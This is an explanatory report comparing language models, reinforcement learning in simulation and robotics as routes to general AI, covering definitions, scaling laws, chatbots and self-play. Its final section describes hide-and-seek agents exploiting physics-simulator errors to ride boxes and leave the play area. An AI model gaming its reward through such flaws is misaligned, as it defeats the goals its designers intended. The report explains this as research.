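# Language models, reinforcement learning in simulation and robotics as paths to artificial general intelligence

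## What are the three paths, and how can they be compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and do most of the cognitive tasks people can. Around 2020, the research groups trying to build AGI divided their effort among three directions: language models, which learn from text; agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds; and robots that learn to act in the physical world. Each direction had advocates who gave it priority and could cite a recent success.

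In January 2020 a team at Google presented Meena, a chatbot for open-domain dialogue, or conversation on any subject. Meena learnt from social media conversations to predict what comes next. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues called the ability to converse freely "likely a requirement for true artificial intelligence". DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, had AlphaStar, an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI had agents that played Dota 2, another complicated video game. OpenAI also had a five-fingered robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube using control software that had practised only in simulation, as Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues reported in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019).

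Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in those years and now runs Anthropic, recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models were then one line of research among many, alongside robotics, separate work on reasoning, and the large-scale game training behind AlphaGo and Dota. The groups overlapped. The show notes of the podcast Manifold describe OpenAI's John Schulman as a researcher on both game worlds and robotics, and list as a topic whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had learned common sense from text alone.

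The choice between paths is older than any of these systems. Turing (1950) ended *Computing machinery and intelligence* by considering where to begin building thinking machines. One option was an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought that people should try both. Game-playing agents descend fairly directly from the first proposal and learning robots from the second. Language models fit neither, because they learn English without sense organs and, in the text-only case, without anyone pointing at the things that words name. Much of the later argument therefore concerns whether words learnt in this way are about the world at all.

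### How the systems learn

A language model starts from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its network is now a transformer, a design that updates its representation of each token by weighing the other tokens in view. The network takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that might follow. The token that did follow serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. Suppose the text runs "she knocked the mug off the" and the model gives "table" a probability of 0.6 and "ceiling" a probability of 0.0001. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true token, so it is −ln 0.6, about 0.5, if the next word is "table", and −ln 0.0001, about 9.2, if it is "ceiling". The training program then shifts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty and repeats the process on the next piece of text.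 Meena was trained on 40 billion words. The trained network can continue any text, so a user can hold a conversation with it by supplying the conversation so far and letting it continue.

Reinforcement learning has no such answer sheet. An agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. In an example from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, guessing one head earns an average of 50 cents a round, and guessing none or two earns 25. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two earns an average of 81 cents. An agent that tries different guesses and tracks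 its winnings will switch to that guess without being told about the bias. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from its observations.

Most tasks are harder than this because the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. A common remedy is to shrink future rewards by a fixed factor for every step of delay. Legg and Hutter calculate that, with a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. A StarCraft match can run to thousands of actions with one win or loss at the end, so the agent needs a great many matches to learn which actions mattered.

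Trial and error on this scale needs a world where failure does no harm, which a simulator provides. A simulator is a program that takes the current state of an artificial world (where things are, how fast they move, how heavy and slippery they are) and the agent's action, and computes the next state, usually with a picture of it and a reward. An ordinary simulator does not learn. If its programmers set the friction of a mug's handle too high, the agent will become skilled with mugs that are too easy to hold, and more practice in the simulator will not reveal the mistake. Engineers have to find it by comparing the simulator with physical measurements. The difference between the simulator and the physical world that makes skills learned in one fail in the other is called the reality gap. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the environment, physical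 or simulated, as both a source of interaction data for training and a source of tasks and disturbances for evaluating the result.

Robots can learn by trial and error too, but physical trials take time and errors can break things. Imitation learning avoids much of this. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer continuously records the camera images and the robot's movements. The policy is then trained to propose a movement from the images, and is corrected according to how far that movement differs from the person's. This is close to next-token prediction, with movements in place of words. One weakness is that this training signal doesn't measure whether the robot succeeds at the task, such as carrying a mug of coffee without spilling it. A small error can also move the robot into a position that the recordings don't cover, where its next error is likely to be larger.

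The three paths share some of these methods. OpenAI's robot hand learnt by reinforcement in a simulator before handling a physical cube, and chatbot developers commonly add reinforcement learning after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The paths differ mainly in where the experience comes from. A language model learns from what people have written, a game agent from a world that people have programmed, and a robot from the physical world.

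### Definitions of AGI, and whether hands count

To say which path is ahead one needs to know where it is supposed to lead, and here definitions differ in a way that matters. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the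 simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Nobody can compute K exactly, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, so the formula defines intelligence but is not a usable test of it.

The formula still clearly ranks some systems. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it earns reward in one rather complicated environment and next to none elsewhere. A trivial program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed scores higher. AlphaStar would score low for the same reason as Deep Blue. Having a body does not in itself raise a system's score, because a hand and a text window are both channels for sending and receiving symbols. A robot would score higher only if its body let it achieve more kinds of goals.

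In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose a way to classify existing systems. They grade a system by performance, from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) up to "Superhuman", and separately as narrow or general. A "Competent AGI" must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as narrow although it played better than 99% of skilled adults. Every AI system they rated as general was a language model. This is partly because they defined "general" as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, so a robot could excel at housework without counting as general. In their view, physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not required for AGI.

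In the third definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues count a system as AGI if it matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems as a percentage, with a tenth of the total for each of ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and speed. They took the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from about a century of data on human ability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. They left out motor skill and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), however, a standard list of the theory's sixteen broad abilities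 includes tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities.

The effect of this omission depends on how much weight sensory and motor ability would otherwise receive. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes a way to interpret the performance of AI systems, draws on the same theory and gives this ability half of the score for generality. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also gives it half and, as a check, uses an alternative that weights it the same as every other domain. As an example, a language model with 57% on the ten cognitive domains and, by assumption, no motor skill can be compared with an imaginary robot that has 10% on the cognitive domains and 80% on motor skill.

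| Weight of motor skill | Language model | Imaginary robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 10% |
| One domain in eleven | 52% | 16% |
| Half of the score | 28.5% | 45% |

The order reverses once motor skill makes up more than about 37% of the total. No experiment can settle what the weight should be. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, notes that people applying a psychometric definition still have discretion over choices such as how to weight the domains, and recommends that they disclose the weighting.

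Some definitions do include physical abilities. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and much valuable work is physical, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, given that the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, proposed five tests, one of which is whether a machine can work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Marcus also co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, which includes no such test. *Physical AI* (2026) defines a separate goal, "Physical AGI", for systems that act effectively across tasks, environments and bodies and can acquire new skills without a redesign for each task. Google DeepMind's more recent framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), takes a middle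 position. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties and puts motor control under one of them, "generation", alongside text and speech production. Shane Legg co-wrote this paper as well as the definitions of 2007 and 2023.

Tan and Jaiswal make the most direct case for a physical criterion in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (2023). They expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until a system has controlled a robot successfully, over a long period, in live and uncontrolled surroundings. They consider the objection that AGI is about high-level learning, planning and reasoning, while obstacle avoidance and motor control belong to robotics. They reply that the same argument would also exclude vision and language, leaving abstract planning that ignores whether a floor will bear the load or a doorway is high enough. This is a good argument against separating intelligence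 from robotics too sharply, but it does not show that motor skill is part of intelligence. People who lose the use of their limbs keep their general intelligence, so motor skill can hardly be necessary for it.

A body could also matter as a means of learning. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirement for AGI, but they allow that embodiment may be necessary for building the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks call for. On that view, a system might need to push and drop things to understand them, even if people only wanted it for conversation. This is an empirical question, and answering it requires a more detailed measure than a single score.

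### Four tests with a mug

Grounding is the connection between a system's internal symbols or representations and the things in the world they refer to. A grounded understanding of objects and physics involves several abilities. If a full mug of coffee stands near the edge of a table with its handle sticking out over the side, a system may be able to name what is there, predict what will happen, say what an intervention would change, or carry out an action. This report uses these four abilities to compare the three paths, but they are not an established benchmark.

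Naming means attaching the right word to the right thing. Given a camera image, the system should pick out the mug, distinguish it from the glass beside it, and report that it is full and close to the edge. A model trained only on text can use the word "mug" correctly but has no image to attach it to. Most current language models also accept images, so they can take the test. Passing it shows that the system can link a word to an appearance, but leaves open whether it has any concept of the mug's weight or the coffee's heat.

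For prediction, suppose somebody's elbow catches the handle. The mug tips when its centre of mass passes the edge, the coffee spills, and from a table 75 centimetres high the mug reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. A system can give its prediction as a sentence, as a video or as a set of positions over time, and success in one form does not guarantee success in another. Sentences are the easiest to fake, because a model's training text may well contain the exact answer to a question such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, one of the samples in Hendrycks and colleagues. Tan and Jaiswal point out that such questions assume gravity, a hard surface and glass that is not shatterproof. Varying these conditions gives a better test, because the familiar answer is then no longer right.

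The third test is whether a system can tell what difference an action would make. Would the coffee have stayed off the carpet if the mug had stood ten centimetres further in? What would have happened if the mug had been empty, or made of steel? A system can predict well without being able to answer such questions, because it can rely on correlations that don't reveal causes. Suppose that, in a large collection of kitchen videos, people lunge towards a mug mostly when it has already begun to tip. A system that has learnt only that lunges and spills go together will correctly expect a spill whenever it sees a lunge, but if asked how to prevent spills, it might wrongly recommend not lunging. To answer correctly, it must know which way the causation runs, and an agent can investigate this by moving mugs and seeing what follows, which a system that only watches cannot do. Written text is a mixed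 case, since people often write down causes and explanations.

The last test is to move the mug to the middle of the table without spilling. The system must choose a grip, a force and a speed, and correct them as the coffee begins to slosh. Burnell and colleagues note that the ability to execute an action can be at least partly separate from the ability to decide on it, and that a correct response may be useless if it comes late. If the mug is already in the air, a response after 0.4 seconds is too late. *Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes simulating a world, which aims to predict how an environment evolves, from embodied agency, which aims for a capability that a body can execute. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to language models by giving several of them control of simulated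 robots and a real four-legged one, through interfaces that ranged from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions.

A system can pass a later test without being able to pass the earlier ones. A factory arm that lifts identical mugs from the same spot all day passes the fourth test in a sense, but it could not even attempt the third. As OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025) explains, robots do best with highly repetitive movements in a carefully controlled environment, so a demonstration of action means little until we know what was new about it. The same is true of the term "zero-shot", which researchers use for a task done without any training on the particular thing being tested. Lifting an unfamiliar mug is easier for a robot in the kitchen where it trained than in a kitchen it has never seen, but both may be called zero-shot.

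## How could predicting text lead to general intelligence?

Language models are trained to predict the next token in a text. People who favor this path to general intelligence believe that a network can become very good at the task only by acquiring much of what people know and some of how they reason. Whether that is plausible depends on what the training score rewards.

### What the score rewards

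Developers choose the tokens before training. A common method is byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts with single characters as tokens and joins the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in the data into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Google's chatbot Meena had a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, and its 40 billion words of training text came to 61 billion tokens.

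The training loss, which researchers call cross-entropy, is the logarithmic penalty for each token, averaged over the whole text:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of predicted tokens, and p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really stood at position t, given the tokens before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, that the network sees "I" to begin with, and that it assigns these invented probabilities:

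| Token to predict | Probability it received | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The loss is the average of the penalties, about 1.54. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is about 4.6. This means that, on average, the network was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no predictor can achieve this on ordinary text because the same words can be followed by "chocolate" or by many other things people like.

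The loss also measures compression. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) shows that with a base-2 logarithm, the penalty for a token is the smallest number of bits needed to encode it for a recipient who has the same model. The three words in the example need 6.6 bits in theory, compared with 168 at the usual eight bits per character. Better prediction therefore produces a shorter file. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most modern AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

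A network can shorten the file a good deal by learning spelling and grammar, which help predict nearly every token. The remaining savings come from predicting things like the last line of a long multiplication, the name of a capital city, or the next move in the record of a chess game. Each requires a different skill, and learning any of them lowers the loss, but by very different amounts. If a network learns a skill that matters for one token in a thousand, and the probability it assigns to those tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the average loss falls by only 0.0045 nats. A large gain in ability can therefore produce only a small drop in loss, and it is impossible to tell from the average loss alone which ability improved.

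### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, working with OpenAI, reported that loss falls along a power law as developers increase network size, data or computing power. The exponent for computing power was about 0.05, so ten times the computation multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computation. The improvement is slow but predictable, so a company could estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

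Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the relation in 2022. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the uncertainty in the text itself, which no network could remove. The second term is the error added by having a finite network, and the third is the error added by having finite data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. The same team's Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and training it took about the same amount of computation. The formula gives it 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, and Chinchilla was indeed the better model, which showed that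 developers had been building networks too large for the data they used.

These formulas are fitted to particular training recipes, which improve over time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of each year's public data and each year's published network design from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. They had to compare the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses are not comparable between models trained on different data.

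### From Meena to ChatGPT

Scaling laws forecast loss, but they don't show whether lower loss makes a system better to talk to. Meena provided early evidence that it does. The network had 2.6 billion parameters and learnt from 341 GB of conversations, more than eight times as much text as GPT-2. Each of the 867 million training examples paired a message with up to seven preceding turns. The best version reached a perplexity of 10.2, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of about one in ten.

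Adiwardana and colleagues measured quality by having people judge whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. Replying "That's nice" to "I love tennis" makes sense, but the same reply would fit dozens of other remarks. The second question was necessary because judges found 70% of a trivial program's replies sensible, even though it answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They found none of its replies specific. The score, called the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, is the mean of the two percentages. People scored 86%, Meena 79%, and the older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot 56% each.

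Across versions of Meena with different sizes and training times, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in this score. This was the most important result for the language path because it suggested that developers could improve conversation by lowering perplexity, which a computer can calculate automatically. The team thought that lower perplexity alone might bring a chatbot to the human score, but warned that the trend might not continue. However, the network by itself scored 72%, and a better way of choosing replies and a hand-written rule against repetition raised the score to 79%.

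The headline score also rested on narrow evidence. The fixed test conversations were mostly small talk, with no arithmetic and few factual questions, and the free conversations lasted 14 to 28 turns. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which presented a rival system, objected that Google had released neither the model nor the test set, and that the testers were employees who knew which bot they were talking to. Adiwardana's team describes the participants as crowd workers who knew they were talking to an experimental chatbot, so the test was not blind on either account. In one published exchange relevant to the understanding of objects, a person asked Meena to imagine seeing a black bird flying around inside an empty giant office, and Meena asked how big the office was and whether it was indoors or outdoors.

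Later in 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters trained on web pages, books and conversation. If a user typed a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, GPT-3 could often continue the pattern with no further training. This meant one predictor could attempt many tasks. It was still awkward to use, because it might follow a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. OpenAI addressed this in 2022 by having people write example answers and rank the network's outputs, then using reinforcement learning to make highly ranked answers more likely. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

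### Why advocates put text first

Free conversation can turn to any subject. A person may ask about tax law, then about a sick dog, then for a joke that involves both, and a system that lacks some kind of knowledge will eventually reveal it. Turing based a test of machine intelligence on this fact in 1950. Free conversation is therefore a demanding target, but a chatbot may appear to meet it without doing so, because judges of a short chat can overlook quite basic gaps, as Meena's score suggests.

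A second argument is that text concisely records what people have already learned. The warning "never put a hot glass dish under the cold tap" conveys in ten words what a robot might have to break several dishes to learn. Text also covers things no robot could learn by handling objects, such as contract law or the causes of the First World War. The argument's weakness is that people seldom write down what every reader already knows, such as that offices are indoors. There is a separate dispute over whether words can mean anything to a system that has never handled physical objects.

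The third argument is the historical record, in which lower loss has come with wider ability. OpenAI measured the loss of its base models, which have had only pretraining, on code they had not seen. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. (These values are not comparable with Meena's, because the text and the tokens differ.) Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

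### The objection that imitators cannot surpass their models

Critics of this path have long argued that a system trained to copy people can at best equal them. The loss function seems to support the critics. Suppose 30% of writers who begin a certain argument make a mistake in the next line. The network gets its best average score by giving the mistake a probability of 0.3, even if part of the network could identify it as a mistake. On this view, training pushes the network to match human writing, errors included, rather than improve on it.

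Yudkowsky replied in 2023 that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone writing "8,051 = 83 × 97" can choose 83 and 97 and multiply them, but a network predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8,051. Similarly, a scientist can read an experiment's result off an instrument, while a network has to predict it from the description of the set-up. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore need abilities that no author had. The objection is therefore wrong about what the loss rewards, but actual training may still never get that far.

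The other reply is that a system need not use its first guess. Meena generated 20 candidate replies and chose the one that the network itself rated most probable, which raised its score by about ten points over a single sample. With 400 candidates, its replies made less sense than with 20, so the network's own rating was not a reliable measure of quality. Suppose instead that a separate program can recognise a correct proof without error, and that a model produces one once in a thousand attempts. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. Reinforcement learning can then make the successful kind of attempt more likely, and the training target becomes a correct proof rather than a match to human writing.

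### Mathematics and software in 2026

In mathematics, the objection has failed for language models as companies actually build them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's language model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude could not have copied the proof, because nobody had written one. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and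 Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "50% time horizon" of models on software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. The January 2026 AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 50 minutes. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, half the earlier estimate of seven. At that rate, the horizon would pass an eight-hour working day about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By late 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000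 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*), and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times could shift a given horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian's reanalysis of 228 tasks found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

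Long software tasks are weaker evidence against the imitation objection than the Riemann proof is, because skilled people can also do them, though more slowly. They do show that a model can stay on track through a long and complicated piece of work, which is very different from what judges tested in Meena.

### How much of this came from predicting text?

The systems behind these results were trained with reinforcement learning as well as on text, so the results do not show what text prediction can do alone. Pretraining loss can roughly separate the two contributions. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).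 If ability rises while the loss stays the same, the gain must have come from something other than better text prediction.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the company's progress in that period came almost entirely after pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

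Then pretraining began to improve quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The multiple depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The data set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

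Explanations for the change of pace differ. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the accumulated research then arrived all at once. If so, the steep line reflects a backlog and may flatten again. Whatever the cause, the analysis undermines the idea that text prediction had no room left to improve.

It does not show that the 2026 results in mathematics came from better prediction. As Techkoll reports, METR found no matching break in two broad indices of capability. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that this skill can raise test scores with little change in the loss.

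In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much of the progress in AI models came from better text prediction, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) did not depend on better text prediction. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies' private models, and the two halves are not really independent, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the pretrained network can already make.

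It is less certain how far the reinforcement half extends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures with the arrival of reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. All three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer automatically, and Epoch AI warns that other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. Lean can check a proof automatically, but the system would need a simulator or a real mug to check a prediction about a mug of coffee near the edge of a table.

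## How could reinforcement learning in simulation lead to general intelligence?

A reinforcement-learning agent in a simulator learns from the rewards its actions earn, so it does not depend on what people have written down. If it pushes a simulated mug off a table, it receives a lower reward, even if nobody has ever described such an accident. Supporters of this path expect an agent to become generally capable with enough practice in a rich enough simulated world, because it could not earn much reward there otherwise.

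### How a reward changes a policy

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the cycle of observation, action and reward in very general terms. The agent can base each action on everything it has observed and done so far, and the environment's response may be partly random. The environment includes everything outside the decision-making system, including the agent's body if it has one.

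The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

In this formula, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a factor below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. E is the average over all possible attempts, weighted by their probability, which is needed because the same policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. With γ = 0.9, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at the third step in half of its attempts, and nothing in the others, has an expected return of 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36.

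In most environments nobody can calculate this average exactly, so the training program estimates it from attempts and shifts the policy accordingly. Suppose an agent has to move a full mug to the middle of the table and can grip it by the handle or by the rim. Its policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the probability p of choosing the handle is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start θ is 0, so p is 0.5. A second network, the critic, predicts a return of 0.4. The agent grips the handle, spills nothing and gets a return of 1, which is 0.6 better than predicted. Researchers call this difference the advantage. A basic update is:

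new θ = old θ + learning rate × advantage × (1 − p)

The last factor measures how strongly θ affects the logarithm of p. With a learning rate of 0.5, θ rises to 0.15 and p to 0.537. If the coffee had spilled and the return had been 0, the advantage would have been −0.4 and p would have fallen to 0.475. Because the result of a single attempt depends heavily on luck, large systems average over thousands of attempts before each update. Each update changes millions of parameters like θ at once. It makes successful actions more frequent but contains no information about why they succeeded.

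### When random play never succeeds

A reinforcement learning update can't improve an agent until some attempts earn more reward than others. For example, a maze might have ten junctions, each with a left and a right turn, and a reward only at the exit. An agent that chooses at random makes all ten correct turns once in 1,024 (2¹⁰) tries on average. With twenty junctions, it succeeds about once in a million tries. Every failed try earns no reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish a try with nine correct turns from one with none.

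One remedy is to add smaller rewards for progress. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that search for information to answer questions. The main reward is a score between 0 and 1 for the answer, and the agent can earn up to 0.25 more for progress in retrieving relevant material. If five attempts all end in equally wrong answers, the bonus still shows which made more progress. The bonus is small enough that a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. However, somebody has to know in advance what counts as progress.

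A curriculum changes the task instead of the reward. If the agent starts at the last junction, random play succeeds half the time. Once it has learnt that turn, it can start one junction earlier, where it again faces only one unknown choice. In the ideal case, where one success is enough to learn a turn, the whole maze takes about 20 tries instead of 1,024. Nobody could design such a sequence by hand for every skill a general agent would need, so researchers looked for ways to produce curricula automatically.

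### Opponents as a curriculum

In self-play, an agent competes against copies of itself. The opponent is always about as good as the agent, so the agent has a chance of winning but seldom wins easily. As one side improves, the task gets harder for the other.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learnt chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in this way. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A neural network took the position as input and produced candidate moves and a predicted result. A search program used these to explore promising lines of play, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's moves and the games' results, and the improved network played the next games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155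 games, lost six and drew the rest.

Silver and colleagues point out that earlier research on Go had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and then struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all three together from a single reward. But board games are an unusually favourable case, because a program can reproduce the rules of chess perfectly and nobody disputes what counts as a win. Although the same learning method worked for several games, DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so each network could play only one game.

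OpenAI moved self-play into a world with objects. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had teams of one to three agents play hide-and-seek among walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each 240-step game, and no reward was given in that period. No agent ever received a reward for touching an object. The policy update was a version of the one above with a limit on how far a single update can change the policy. Over hundreds of millions of games, six strategies appeared in turn:

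| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| At first | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

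The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride boxes only because they had been programmed to push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. If an agent was holding the box beneath it, the box moved with it. Some hiders also left the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. An agent learns whatever earns reward in the simulator, including behavior that exploits errors in the physics.

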